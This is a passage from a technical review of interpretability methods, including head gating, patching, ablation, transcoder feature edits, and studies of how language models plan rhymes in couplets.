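| Head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitation (G⁻) | Interference (1 − G⁺) | Irrelevance (G⁺ × (1 − G⁻)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with the task | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Hurts the task | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Makes no difference | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

The paper also prints the irrelevance score with the two gates swapped. That version would give the third head a score near zero, so the researchers presumably meant the version in the table.

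Because the loss covers every token of the target text, the target can be a whole written solution. But the researcher has to supply that text, and the model predicts each token from the supplied tokens before it (teacher forcing). The gates therefore show which heads help the model predict one solution, and these may not be the heads it needs to find a solution. If the task is to write a poem, the target would be one of many possible poems, and a head could score well for predicting its line breaks rather than its rhymes.

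### Different fits find different heads

The researchers tested four Llama 3 models, with one to eight billion parameters, on maths solutions, questions about syntax and questions about everyday knowledge. They fitted the gates ten times for each model and task, with a different random seed each time.

The scores were checked by switching heads on and off in the G⁺ version, in order of score. Removing facilitating heads made the target text less likely, removing irrelevant heads changed little, and removing interfering heads made it more likely. The scores therefore predict the effect of removing a head, at least when the model's other heads are already gated.

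The model used the most heads on the maths solutions, where about 53% had a facilitation score of at least 0.5, compared with 26% on syntax and 27% on everyday knowledge. This may reflect the difficulty of multi-step problems, but the maths texts also require the model to handle English, arithmetic and mathematical notation.

The results varied a lot between seeds. Across all the tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one fit, but on syntax, at most 1.5% of any model's heads were facilitating in all ten fits. Maths was more consistent, with 18% to 38% of heads facilitating in all ten.

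The "or" circuit shows how this can happen. If either of two heads is enough for the task, training with a negative λ can switch off one but not both. One fit may keep head A and label head B irrelevant, while another does the reverse. "Irrelevant" therefore means only that the model can do the task without that head as long as it has the others. The researchers conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that overlap little and are each enough for the task. Some of the variation may also come from the fitting process, so a head that appears in every fit is a safer finding than one that appears once.

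The researchers also compared the gates with patching on tasks that have clean and corrupted prompts. Some were simple word tasks, such as giving a country's capital, and others were abstract patterns, such as repeating the first word after a different one. Heads that mattered in patching had much higher facilitation scores than the rest. The comparison used each head's highest score from 10 or 20 fits, so it shows that these heads belong to at least one sufficient set, but not that every sufficient set includes them.

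### Separating examples from instructions

The basic method doesn't show which part of a task a head supports. Suppose a prompt lists ten pairs of opposites, followed by a new word whose opposite the model should give. The model has to work out the task from the examples, which is called in-context learning, and then find the right word. Heads that support either step will have high facilitation scores.

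The contrastive variant separates the two with another version of the task, which states the instruction and gives only one example. It trains a single set of gates to do well on one version and badly on the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

Here λ is negative, so the gates should keep the heads that the retained version needs and switch off those that only the forgotten version needs.

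The researchers fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was turning singular nouns into plurals, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct had these accuracies:

| Gates | Prompts with ten examples | Prompts with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Retain examples, forget instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Retain instructions, forget examples | 0% | 21% |

The gating in the second row removed the ability to follow the instruction and left in-context learning almost intact. Trying to remove in-context learning and keep instruction following worked much less well, because accuracy on the instruction prompts also fell sharply. Across the six tasks, performance held up in four when the examples version was the one to keep, and in three when it was the instruction version. Some heads therefore seem to contribute to both versions, and how many depends on the task.

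An accuracy of 0% doesn't necessarily mean that the gates removed an ability. The loss rewards making the right answer as unlikely as possible, so the heads left on after training may together steer the model towards wrong answers. Testing on a new task makes it unlikely that the gates only suppress particular words, but they could still disrupt every prompt in that format.

This variant requires a comparison between two sets of prompts. For an open-ended task, these are often much easier to write than two prompts with matching tokens.

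### Ranking heads from gradients

Another way to search for heads is to use gradients, which measure how a small change in each internal value or weight would affect the output. Attribution patching uses them to estimate the results of many patches without running each one:

$$\text{estimated effect} \approx (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_a M$$

Here a is an activation and M is the output measure, such as the logit difference. The estimate is fast, but it still requires a corrupted prompt to calculate the difference between the activations.

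Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, use paraphrases of the same prompt instead. They reason that the gradients of paraphrases should share whatever belongs to the task and differ in whatever belongs to the wording. Their method has four steps:

1. Take 100 examples of a task, each in five paraphrases. For each paraphrase, calculate the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, then average the five.
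2. Group the heads in each layer together, and do the same for the parts of its MLP. For each group, use singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, and keep enough directions to account for 95% of the gradients' squared size.
3. Measure how consistent each group's gradients are by scaling them to length 1, averaging them and taking the length of the result. This is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if they cancel out.
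4. Work out how much of the directions from step 2 lies in each head's weights, adjust for the number of weights, and multiply by the group's consistency.

The main results cover six tasks in GPT-2 small, including the John and Mary sentences, subject-verb agreement and naming a country's capital. Zhang and colleagues patched the heads each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the model's behaviour changed. Their ranking did about as well as attribution patching on all six tasks, and better among the top ten heads on four. On the John and Mary task, its top ten heads all belonged to the known 26-head circuit. Rankings based on only the size or only the consistency of the same gradients did worse.

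All six tasks have natural clean and corrupted prompts, and the comparison depends on them. This makes the tasks suitable for validating the method, but the results don't show that it works on open-ended output. The loss compares the logits or probabilities of right and wrong answers, so the method still needs a known answer even though it doesn't need a corrupted prompt. A request for a poem, for example, is easy to paraphrase, but no single pair of tokens represents success and failure.

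A gradient also predicts the effect of a small change, which may differ from the effect of switching a head off. Zhang and colleagues see their method as a complement to patching and suggest using it to choose what to patch.

### When other heads compensate

Ablating a head measures only the part of its effect that the rest of the model can't make up for, which may be much less than the head normally contributes. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, the bottle would still have broken, because Billy's rock would have hit it.

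In GPT-2 small, the name mover heads normally produce the answer, and their backups would take over if the name movers were switched off. When the researchers noised each group separately, the backups had an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. They then held some later heads at their values from the unpatched run so that those heads couldn't compensate. Averaged over many choices of which heads to patch and which to hold fixed, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

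For noising, the fixed values come from the original prompt, so a researcher could use the same idea in an ablation without a second prompt. But fixing a head also blocks the effects that normally pass through it. Some heads in the John and Mary circuit matter because they affect what the name movers attend to, and removing them would seem to do little if the name movers were fixed. The method's results were mixed. Fixing all the eligible later heads made the selected circuits worse on every measure in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 1.7B, it made them more specific to the task but worse on the other two measures.

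Vaidyanathan and colleagues also searched for sets of heads that reduce performance most when patched together, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. They scored each ranking of heads by how much performance the model lost when they patched the top-ranked heads, relative to patching all heads, with extra weight on small sets. Over 15 combinations of model and task, their method averaged 0.65 with one configuration per model, compared with 0.64 for testing each head separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search took about 15 minutes instead of 97. The search requires prompt pairs, unlike the gates in *Causal Head Gating*, which also act on all the heads together.

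Heads can interact in ways other than backing each other up. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues replaced head outputs in GPT-2 small with outputs from prompts containing three unrelated names. Replacing the 26 heads of the John and Mary circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68.

For any two groups of heads, A and B, the combined effect is:

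$$\text{effect}(A \text{ and } B) = \text{effect}(A) + \text{effect}(B) + \text{interaction}$$

Here, 3.68 = 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52, apart from rounding. Removing the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone. Because the effect changes sign, no single number can describe these heads' importance. A researcher can at least check for this by removing groups both separately and together.

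### When the altered activations are unnatural

An ablation can also put the model in an unnatural state, in which its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural activations with those produced by three methods that edit directions or features. For all three methods, the edited activations differed from natural ones more than natural activations differed from each other. They didn't test head ablation, but replacing a head's output with zeros or an average raises the same concern. If a head's natural outputs formed a ring, for example, their average would lie in the empty centre.

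The researchers built a small network to show how an unnatural activation can mislead. It sorts inputs into classes A and B using three units, and chooses A if any unit is active. The third unit computes

$$\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

and is never active on natural inputs. One natural input from class B is (0, 0, 1, 0). To turn it into an A, the researchers add the difference between the average A and the average B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit now gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, while the other two units give zero. The network answers A, as expected, but through a unit that plays no part when it classifies real examples of A.

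Some unnatural activations are harmless. If an intervention adds v to an activation h, and the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output stays the same. Grant and colleagues also point out that a change can be harmless in one context and alter the output in another, so they recommend testing interventions in several contexts.

Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones with the same meaning. In an experiment on a language model, the penalty made the edited activations more natural without reducing accuracy. To use it, a researcher has to know which variables the activations represent and have natural examples of each combination. This is possible in a synthetic task but rarely in a poem or a proof. They also say they have no reliable way to tell harmful changes from harmless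 ones.

For head ablation, a simpler check is to repeat the experiment with several replacements, as Li and colleagues did for latent reasoning steps.

### When written reasoning bypasses the damage

Switching off attention heads that a model needs to answer directly may not affect its answer when it reasons in writing first. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues found an extreme case of this in Gemma-4-26B, a model that reads images and text (*Matching Object or Relation?*, 2026).

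The model sees two sample images with a made-up label and has to choose which of two new images should get the same label. In one trial, both samples show three shapes in the pattern small, large, small. One new image has the same pattern with different objects, and the other reuses objects from the samples in a different pattern. The measure is how often the model chooses the image with the matching pattern.

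To find the heads responsible, the researchers patched between prompts in which the two new images had swapped places. A few heads accounted for most of the effect. The researchers then set to zero the three heads that most favoured the matching pattern, and the model's direct answers fell to chance. With those heads still at zero, the model chose the matching pattern 100% of the time when it reasoned in writing first.

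Minegishi and colleagues conclude that when the model reasons in writing, it reaches the answer by a separate route through language. This is plausible, because once the model has written "small, large, small", it can compare words instead of images. But their result doesn't identify which heads that route uses.

A researcher who tested only the final answer after reasoning would have concluded that the three heads don't matter. Testing only direct answers might have led them to think the model can't recognise the pattern without those heads. Scoring both avoids these mistakes. If ablating the heads doesn't change the final answer, the researcher can read or resample the reasoning to see where the missing information came back.

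Written reasoning doesn't always make up for removed heads. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the heads they had linked to deductions, the models could no longer produce correct steps. But Nguyen and colleagues had searched for heads that help models write out their reasoning, while Minegishi and colleagues had searched for heads that help them answer directly.

### Whether to prefer patching

Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to use activation patching rather than ablation in most situations. This is sound advice when a task has a good pair of prompts, because the pair provides a controlled comparison that ablation lacks.

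Ablation's other problems are weaker reasons to prefer patching, because patching shares them. Both studies of compensation and interaction in GPT-2 small replaced activations with ones from other prompts, not with zeros. Patching can also create unnatural states. In an example from Grant and colleagues, natural activations fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle although both values are natural. Similarly, a patched head's output may be natural by itself but never occur naturally with the other activations in the run.

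The main advantage of patching is therefore its controlled comparison, which depends on the quality of the prompt pair. If a researcher has to improvise a corrupted prompt that differs in length, topic and style, patching will find heads that respond to any of those differences. An ablation with a clear measure of success may then be more informative. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues have compared the two approaches on long answers.

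Researchers can use ablation to find heads that matter, then patching to study what they do. *Causal Head Gating* recommends this order because its gates identify important heads without explaining their function. For an open-ended task, the gates could narrow the search to a manageable number of heads, and the researcher could then build a matched pair of prompts for one smaller part of the task. Researchers can also patch first and then ablate the heads they found to check whether the model needs them, as in the experiments on deductions and image patterns.

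Switching off a whole head is a coarse intervention because it removes everything the head adds to the residual stream. A more precise intervention would remove a single concept, such as a planned rhyme word, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

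## Editing the features of a planned rhyme

Many second lines can complete a rhyming couplet, so a researcher can't say in advance which one a model should write. But the line has to rhyme with the first, which gives the researcher something to measure, because a program can check rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model could produce a rhyme. In improvisation, the model writes whatever makes sense and picks a rhyming word only at the end of the line. In planning, it settles on the last word early and writes a line that leads up to it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find the model's representation of the last word before the model writes it, then remove it or replace it with another word's. This requires editing a single concept, which switching off a whole attention head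 can't do.

### Features and transcoders

A single neuron in an MLP layer often responds to several unrelated things, so changing the neuron affects all of them. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates the MLP layer with a much larger number of units, called features. It takes the MLP's input h, calculates the feature activations z and predicts the MLP's output y:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

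The function f sets low values to zero. Training rewards the transcoder for predicting the output accurately and for using few features at a time. As a result, most features are zero on any given token, and many respond to one recognisable concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely.

Each feature's column in W_dec is the vector it contributes to the MLP's output. To edit features, the researcher changes z to z′ and adds the difference, W_dec(z′ − z), to the real MLP's output. For example, suppose a "rabbit" feature has an activation of 4 and a "green" feature has an activation of 0. Setting "rabbit" to 0 subtracts four times its vector, and setting "green" to 5 adds five times its vector. The rest of the output stays the same, including anything the transcoder failed to capture.

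Zero is a more natural value for a feature than for an attention head, because most features are zero on most tokens. But many experiments set features to negative values or to several times their usual activation, which may put the model in an unnatural state.

### Finding candidates from one prompt

A model can have millions of features, so the researcher needs a way to find the few that matter for a particular word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this with an attribution graph, also called a feature circuit, which they calculate from a single prompt:

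1. Run the model on the prompt and describe each MLP's output as a sum of features. Add an error term for whatever the features miss.
2. Fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from every other position, at their values from this run. Fix the scaling factors that normalise each layer's input as well.
3. Choose an output token, such as "rabbit", and work backwards to find the features that contributed to its logit, then the features that contributed to those.
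4. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output.

Fixing the attention patterns and scaling factors makes the connections between features linear. The input to any feature t is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, where the contribution of feature s is its activation times a connection weight:

$$\text{contribution}_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a "say rabbit" feature just before the last word receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "rabbit" feature earlier in the text, 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 from a feature for hunger, and 0.4 from error terms. Its total input is 3, and two thirds of that comes from the earlier "rabbit" feature.

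Unlike attribution patching, the attribution graph uses the activation itself, which amounts to comparing it with zero, so it needs no corrupted prompt. But without a pair of prompts, there is no controlled comparison. The graph includes everything that made "rabbit" more likely, even features that would be active before any noun, so the researcher has to read the features' labels to pick out the interesting ones.

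The graph also describes an imitation of the model, built with what Ameisen and colleagues call a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of about 22%. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by editing the features in the original model.

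Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also can't show why the attention heads attended to a position, only what information they moved from it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to add the missing explanation to the graphs.

### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found important features active on the newline token, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the last word.

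According to the graph, the word "it" at the end of the first line activates features for its rhyme sound. On the newline, these activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features then feed into "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for planned words and rhyme sounds at the newline and injecting others. These edits strongly affected the probability of the last word. They then tried one edit at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting a "green" feature that they had found in another poem. This edit changed the last word only at the newline. They tested the effect of position in only one poem. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the study doesn't report steering strengths, which makes the experiment hard to repeat exactly.

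The planned word also seemed to influence the words before it. A second graph, traced back from "like", showed that the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with wording that suited "habit". They also let the model rewrite the whole line after each edit, with 500 samples per experiment, and found that it restructured the line to reach the new ending.

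To test whether this worked beyond one couplet, they injected "rabbit" and "green" features into 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the "green" feature led to "Upon the meadow's verdant green" and the "rabbit" feature to "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither line rhymes with "light", so the test shows that injecting a feature can determine a line's last word even when that breaks the rhyme. It doesn't show how the model normally chooses a word that rhymes.

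One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". The researchers may have counted close synonyms as successes, or included this line by mistake. The line suggests that the feature represents something broader than the exact word.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The 70% result doesn't show which explanation is right, because it measures how often the model follows a planned word that the researchers inserted, not how often it plans one itself.

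### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two testable conditions on a model's internal representation of a word or concept it hasn't yet written.

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word later, with at least one other token in between.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

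They count a model as planning only if it meets both conditions. Their example of meeting just one is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning. But the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was called, so it didn't choose that word to lead up to "Austin".

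With a rhyme, too, changing the last word doesn't show that the model planned the line around it. Suppose a model writes "She walked alone throughout the night", and editing a representation changes "night" to "day". The edited representation clearly affects the last word, but both words fit the line equally well, so the model could have written the earlier words without planning either ending. To show that the model planned the line around "night", the researcher has to show that changing the planned word also changes the earlier words to suit the new ending.

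A line that fits its ending closely isn't enough by itself to show backward planning. "His hunger was like a starving" can hardly end in anything but an animal, but the model might have written those words because the first line was about food, and only then chosen "rabbit" because it happened to rhyme. The edits to the word "like" are therefore more important evidence of backward planning than the edits to the last word. Lindsey and colleagues measured how often the last word changed, but they give only examples of changes to the rest of the line and don't report how often it suited the new ending.

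Hanna and Ameisen's definition also excludes cases where a future word can be read from the model's activations but the model isn't planning. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future tokens, but it doesn't need a plan. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal. A probe (a small network trained to read information from activations) could often predict the animal from the end of the prompt, particularly in Llama 3 8B. But when they replaced all the activations at the last token with those from a story that led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The sentences were also too general to suggest planning, since many animals could be "small" and "curious".

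### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen first tested short plans, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A typical prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". The article depends on the noun that follows it, so a model can reliably choose the right article only if it already has some information about the noun. Each prompt also included one completed example so that the model would answer in the right form.

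The answer in this task is a single token that can be checked, unlike a whole line of verse. The dataset contained 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 required "an". All the models did well when the right article was "a", the more common one. When it was "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", the mid-sized models did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time.

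To find possible planning features, the researchers looked for features that were active on the word "is" and connected with the expected noun. A feature qualified if it made the noun or its opening letters more likely, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They then edited these features in two ways:

1. On prompts where the model chose the right article, they set the features to zero.
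2. On prompts where it chose the wrong one, they multiplied the features' activations by five.

Zeroing the features made "an" less likely when it was the right answer, and amplifying them made it much more likely. Neither edit had much effect when the right answer was "a". This suggests that the model writes "a" by default and needs the planned word only to write "an" instead. Amplifying the same number of randomly chosen features didn't improve performance, so the effect depends on which features are amplified.

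The edits also worked in the models with four and eight billion parameters, which often failed to write "an" without an edit. When they failed, they had far fewer active planning features than when they succeeded. These smaller models therefore seem to have part of the mechanism but don't use it reliably.

A simpler explanation is that the vector the "accountant" feature writes raises the logit of "an" directly. Combined with a general tendency to write an article, that could be enough to make the model choose "an", without any intermediate step from the noun to its article. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the edits while holding all the other features at their original values. This blocks second-order effects, in which one feature changes another that then changes the output.

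For example, suppose amplifying the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" from 30% to 80% in the normal test. If the probability still reaches 80% with the other features held fixed, the effect is direct, but if it stays near 30%, the effect depends on other features responding. The actual result was closer to the second case. With the other features held fixed, zeroing did much less damage than in the normal test, and amplifying hurt the model as often as it helped. The planned noun therefore acts largely through other features, probably those the researchers had labelled as promoting "a" or "an".

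Another objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word and so have no plan. The researchers found similar results on prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to write "is" because the next number is 1, and "is 1 dog left" is hard to see as a single word. Small models could do the subtraction but still wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", so they weren't using the answer to choose the verb.

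The mechanism didn't extend to every kind of agreement. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, the models had few planning features and editing them did little. In ten Chinese sentences, Hanna and Ameisen swapped the planning features of one noun for those of another to see whether the model would change the measure word before the noun. The success rate rose with model size, from 20% to about 52%. They conclude that models learn to plan separately for different tasks rather than through one general mechanism.

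### Steering the rhyme in 985 couplets

For longer plans, the researchers used 985 opening lines generated by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so the models being tested couldn't have memorised them. Each tested model wrote the second line, choosing the most likely token at each step. After "Whispers of winter kiss the thawing spring", the eight-billion-parameter model wrote "Beneath the snow, the seeds begin to sing", while the smallest model's line ended in "gone".

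The larger models produced a full rhyme in more than half of the couplets, and the smaller models did so less often. The rate reached about 60% at 14 billion parameters. When only the vowel had to match, as in "craze" and "page", the rate was over 70% at eight billion parameters and about 80% at 14 billion.

Unlike the feature circuits in Claude, those in these models didn't contain a planned word at the start of the second line. The models usually began that line with little sign of a plan. Near its end, features that detect the approaching end of a line made attention heads attend to the end of the first line. The heads copied the rhyme sound from there, and the model used it to choose a word.

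The circuits leave out changes in attention, so Hanna and Ameisen tested this part separately. When they suppressed the features for the approaching end of a line, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly. Amplifying these features early in the line made the models rhyme more than two tokens too soon. Sometimes the models produced a string of rhymes, such as "Beneath the gray lay stray".

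The researchers then tried to change the rhyme by multiplying the activations of the original rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and injecting the rhyme features of another couplet at seven times their original activations. The eight- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% if only the vowel had to match. This is fairly high, considering that even the 14-billion-parameter model found a full rhyme only 60% of the time without editing. The rhyme features probably matter more than these results suggest, because the rules for finding them missed some.

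These results meet the condition for forward planning, since a representation in the first line determines a word at the end of the second. But the condition is weak, because a model could meet it by storing a rhyme sound at the end of the first line and not using it until near the end of the second.

### Regenerating the last word

In the two largest models, steering changed the earlier words of the line, and the steered line diverged from the original sooner than lines that differed only through random sampling. In the two smallest, steering had no more effect than sampling. A change in the earlier words doesn't prove backward planning, because steering could disturb the wording without making it suit the new rhyme.

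Hanna and Ameisen therefore removed the last word from the original and steered versions of each line and asked the model to supply it again. If steering had led the model to write a line that fit the new rhyme, the model should have been more likely to produce that rhyme after the steered wording than after the original.

With steering still on, the models produced the new rhyme about equally often whether the preceding wording had been written with steering or for the original rhyme, so the steered wording was no better suited to the new rhyme. When steering was turned off after the steered wording, the models still returned to the original rhyme about 60% of the time.

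After the original wording, the models produced the original rhyme almost 100% of the time. The researchers had kept only couplets that the model rhymed successfully, so this rate was almost guaranteed and is weak evidence that the original wording suited the original rhyme better. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of backward planning in these couplets, although the results for the largest models lean slightly towards it.

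The test might miss some backward planning. Words that share a rhyme sound such as "-ay" have many meanings and grammatical roles, so a line can suit one of these words without making the whole group more likely. A test for a single word, such as "rabbit", can detect a more specific change in wording.

The researchers found some features of this kind in the 14-billion-parameter model. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active slightly before the model wrote that word. The researchers amplified such features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. The models sometimes adapted their wording to the feature's word, as in "She saw a cat in the night" or "a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the wording to it. These features may help a model plan a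 short phrase, but the experiment doesn't show that they help it plan a whole line.

### Why Claude and Qwen3 gave different results

The two studies' results are compatible, because they tested different models and made different edits. Lindsey and colleagues injected features for specific words into Claude, while Hanna and Ameisen's main couplet experiment injected features for sounds into Qwen3 models. The Claude study also used a cross-layer transcoder, while the Qwen3 study used a separate transcoder for each layer. Claude may plan a line where these Qwen3 models don't, but the choice of features could explain part of the difference in results.

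Hanna and Ameisen suggest that scale is one reason, since both kinds of planning improved with model size, and forward planning improved first. Their evidence comes from one family of models with up to 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't repeat the feature edits on Claude, because its weights aren't public. They can do similar experiments on open models with the library that Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced, if someone has trained suitable transcoders.

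A negative result from feature editing is also hard to interpret. If no feature for the planned word appears at the newline, the model may not have a plan, or the transcoder may not have captured it. Copying the entire residual stream at the newline from a poem with a different rhyme avoids this problem, because it transfers all the information there, whether or not the transcoder has a feature for it.

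## Patching between poems with different rhymes

A researcher can make a clean and corrupted pair for a poem by changing only the word that sets the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) does this with five pairs of opening lines. One prompt contains an instruction to write a rhyming couplet and the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," while its partner replaces "fright" with "fear". Both prompts also contain the first words of the second line, "and hoped that", and the model writes the rest.

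The token positions match and the two lines mean nearly the same thing, so a patch from one prompt to the other carries little besides the change of rhyme. But there is still no single right answer, because many words rhyme with "fear". Ma and Rui therefore sampled many second lines and counted how many ended in the corrupted prompt's rhyme family, meaning the words that rhyme with the end of its first line. After one patch, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which counts as a success even though "appear" is in neither prompt.

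The patches are a form of noising, but the score measures whether the new rhyme appears rather than whether the old one is lost. A patch that only damages the output rarely counts as a success, because a damaged line seldom ends in the new rhyme by chance.

Some rhymes turn up even without a patch. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports that words such as "light" are very common in poems by every model it studied. One of Ma and Rui's corrupted prompts ends in "night", so a line that would have ended in "light" without the patch still counts as a success. The best safeguard is to measure how often unpatched lines end in the new rhyme. Ma and Rui used different controls, replacing the last word's activation with zeros or with one from a sentence about the weather. Both controls produced the new rhyme close to 0% of the time. The score can also miss successes because its pronouncing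 dictionary doesn't cover every valid rhyme.

### Reading the rhyme at the newline

Before patching, Ma and Rui checked whether the newline after the first line contains information about the coming rhyme. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and let each tested model write its own. They then trained linear probes to predict the model's rhyming word from a single activation h:

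$$\text{predicted probabilities} = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Training determines the values of W and b, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The researchers trained each probe on 1,000 couplets and tested it on the other 200.

Normally, a word is easier to predict from positions closer to it. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead were no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the newline on average, yet probes at the newline predicted it much better than probes at the first few positions of the second line.

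This advantage grew with model size. In Gemma-3, Google's family of open models, the largest gap in accuracy between the newline and the next position rose from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the largest models showed a clear gap, but those with up to eight billion parameters did not.

The probes don't show that a model uses this information to write the line. Attention heads at the newline may pick up the sound of the word before it without any later part of the model using the result.

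### Patching the last word and the newline

Ma and Rui tested whether the models use the information by replacing the whole residual stream at one position, either in a single layer or in every layer at once. The table shows how often the model switched to the new rhyme when they patched every layer.

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
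| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3 27B often changed its rhyme when the researchers patched the newline. The next highest rate was 7%, in three sizes of Qwen3. Without an unpatched baseline, it is hard to tell a small effect from rhymes that would have occurred anyway.

The high rates at the last word are not evidence of planning. In the first few layers, replacing the activation at "fright" with the one at "fear" is much like editing the prompt, so any model that can rhyme should change its rhyme. The newline is a better test because that token is the same in both prompts, so any information it carries about the rhyme must have come from the word before.

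Patching one layer at a time shows when this happens. In Gemma-3 27B, patching the last word worked well in early layers but much less well from around layer 30. Patching the newline became effective at about the same depth and peaked at 63% in layer 33. This would be expected if the model copies the rhyme to the newline around layer 30, because the newline would have no rhyme to transfer before then, and changing the last word afterwards would be too late to affect the copy. Patching the comma between the two positions or the words at the start of the second line had almost no effect.

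Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B provide the clearest examples of information that can be decoded but is apparently not used. In both models, probes could decode the rhyme at the newline, but replacing all the activations there almost never changed the rhyme the model wrote.

### How precise is the 63%?

Each rate comes from 100 lines, 20 from each of five prompt pairs. Lines from the same pair are not independent, because some rhymes are easier to switch to than others. In layer 33 of Gemma-3 27B, the rate was 40% for one pair and 90% for another.

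Ma and Rui therefore used a cluster bootstrap for their intervals, which resamples whole pairs instead of single lines. Suppose the five pairs had rates of 40, 50, 60, 75 and 90%, which average 63%. A program draws five pairs at random, allowing repeats, and averages their rates. One draw might include the first pair twice and leave out the last, giving (40 + 40 + 50 + 60 + 75)/5 = 53%. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages from 10,000 draws.

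They report an interval of 48 to 78%, which is about what these invented rates would give. Treating all 100 lines as independent would give 53 to 72%, which is too narrow. Even the wider interval may be somewhat too narrow, since five pairs are very few to resample.

Sampling more lines from the same pairs wouldn't make the estimate much more precise. With the invented rates, the standard error (the typical sampling error) is about 9 percentage points. Unlimited samples from the same five pairs would reduce it only to about 8 points, but spreading the same total of 100 lines over 20 pairs would reduce it to about 6.

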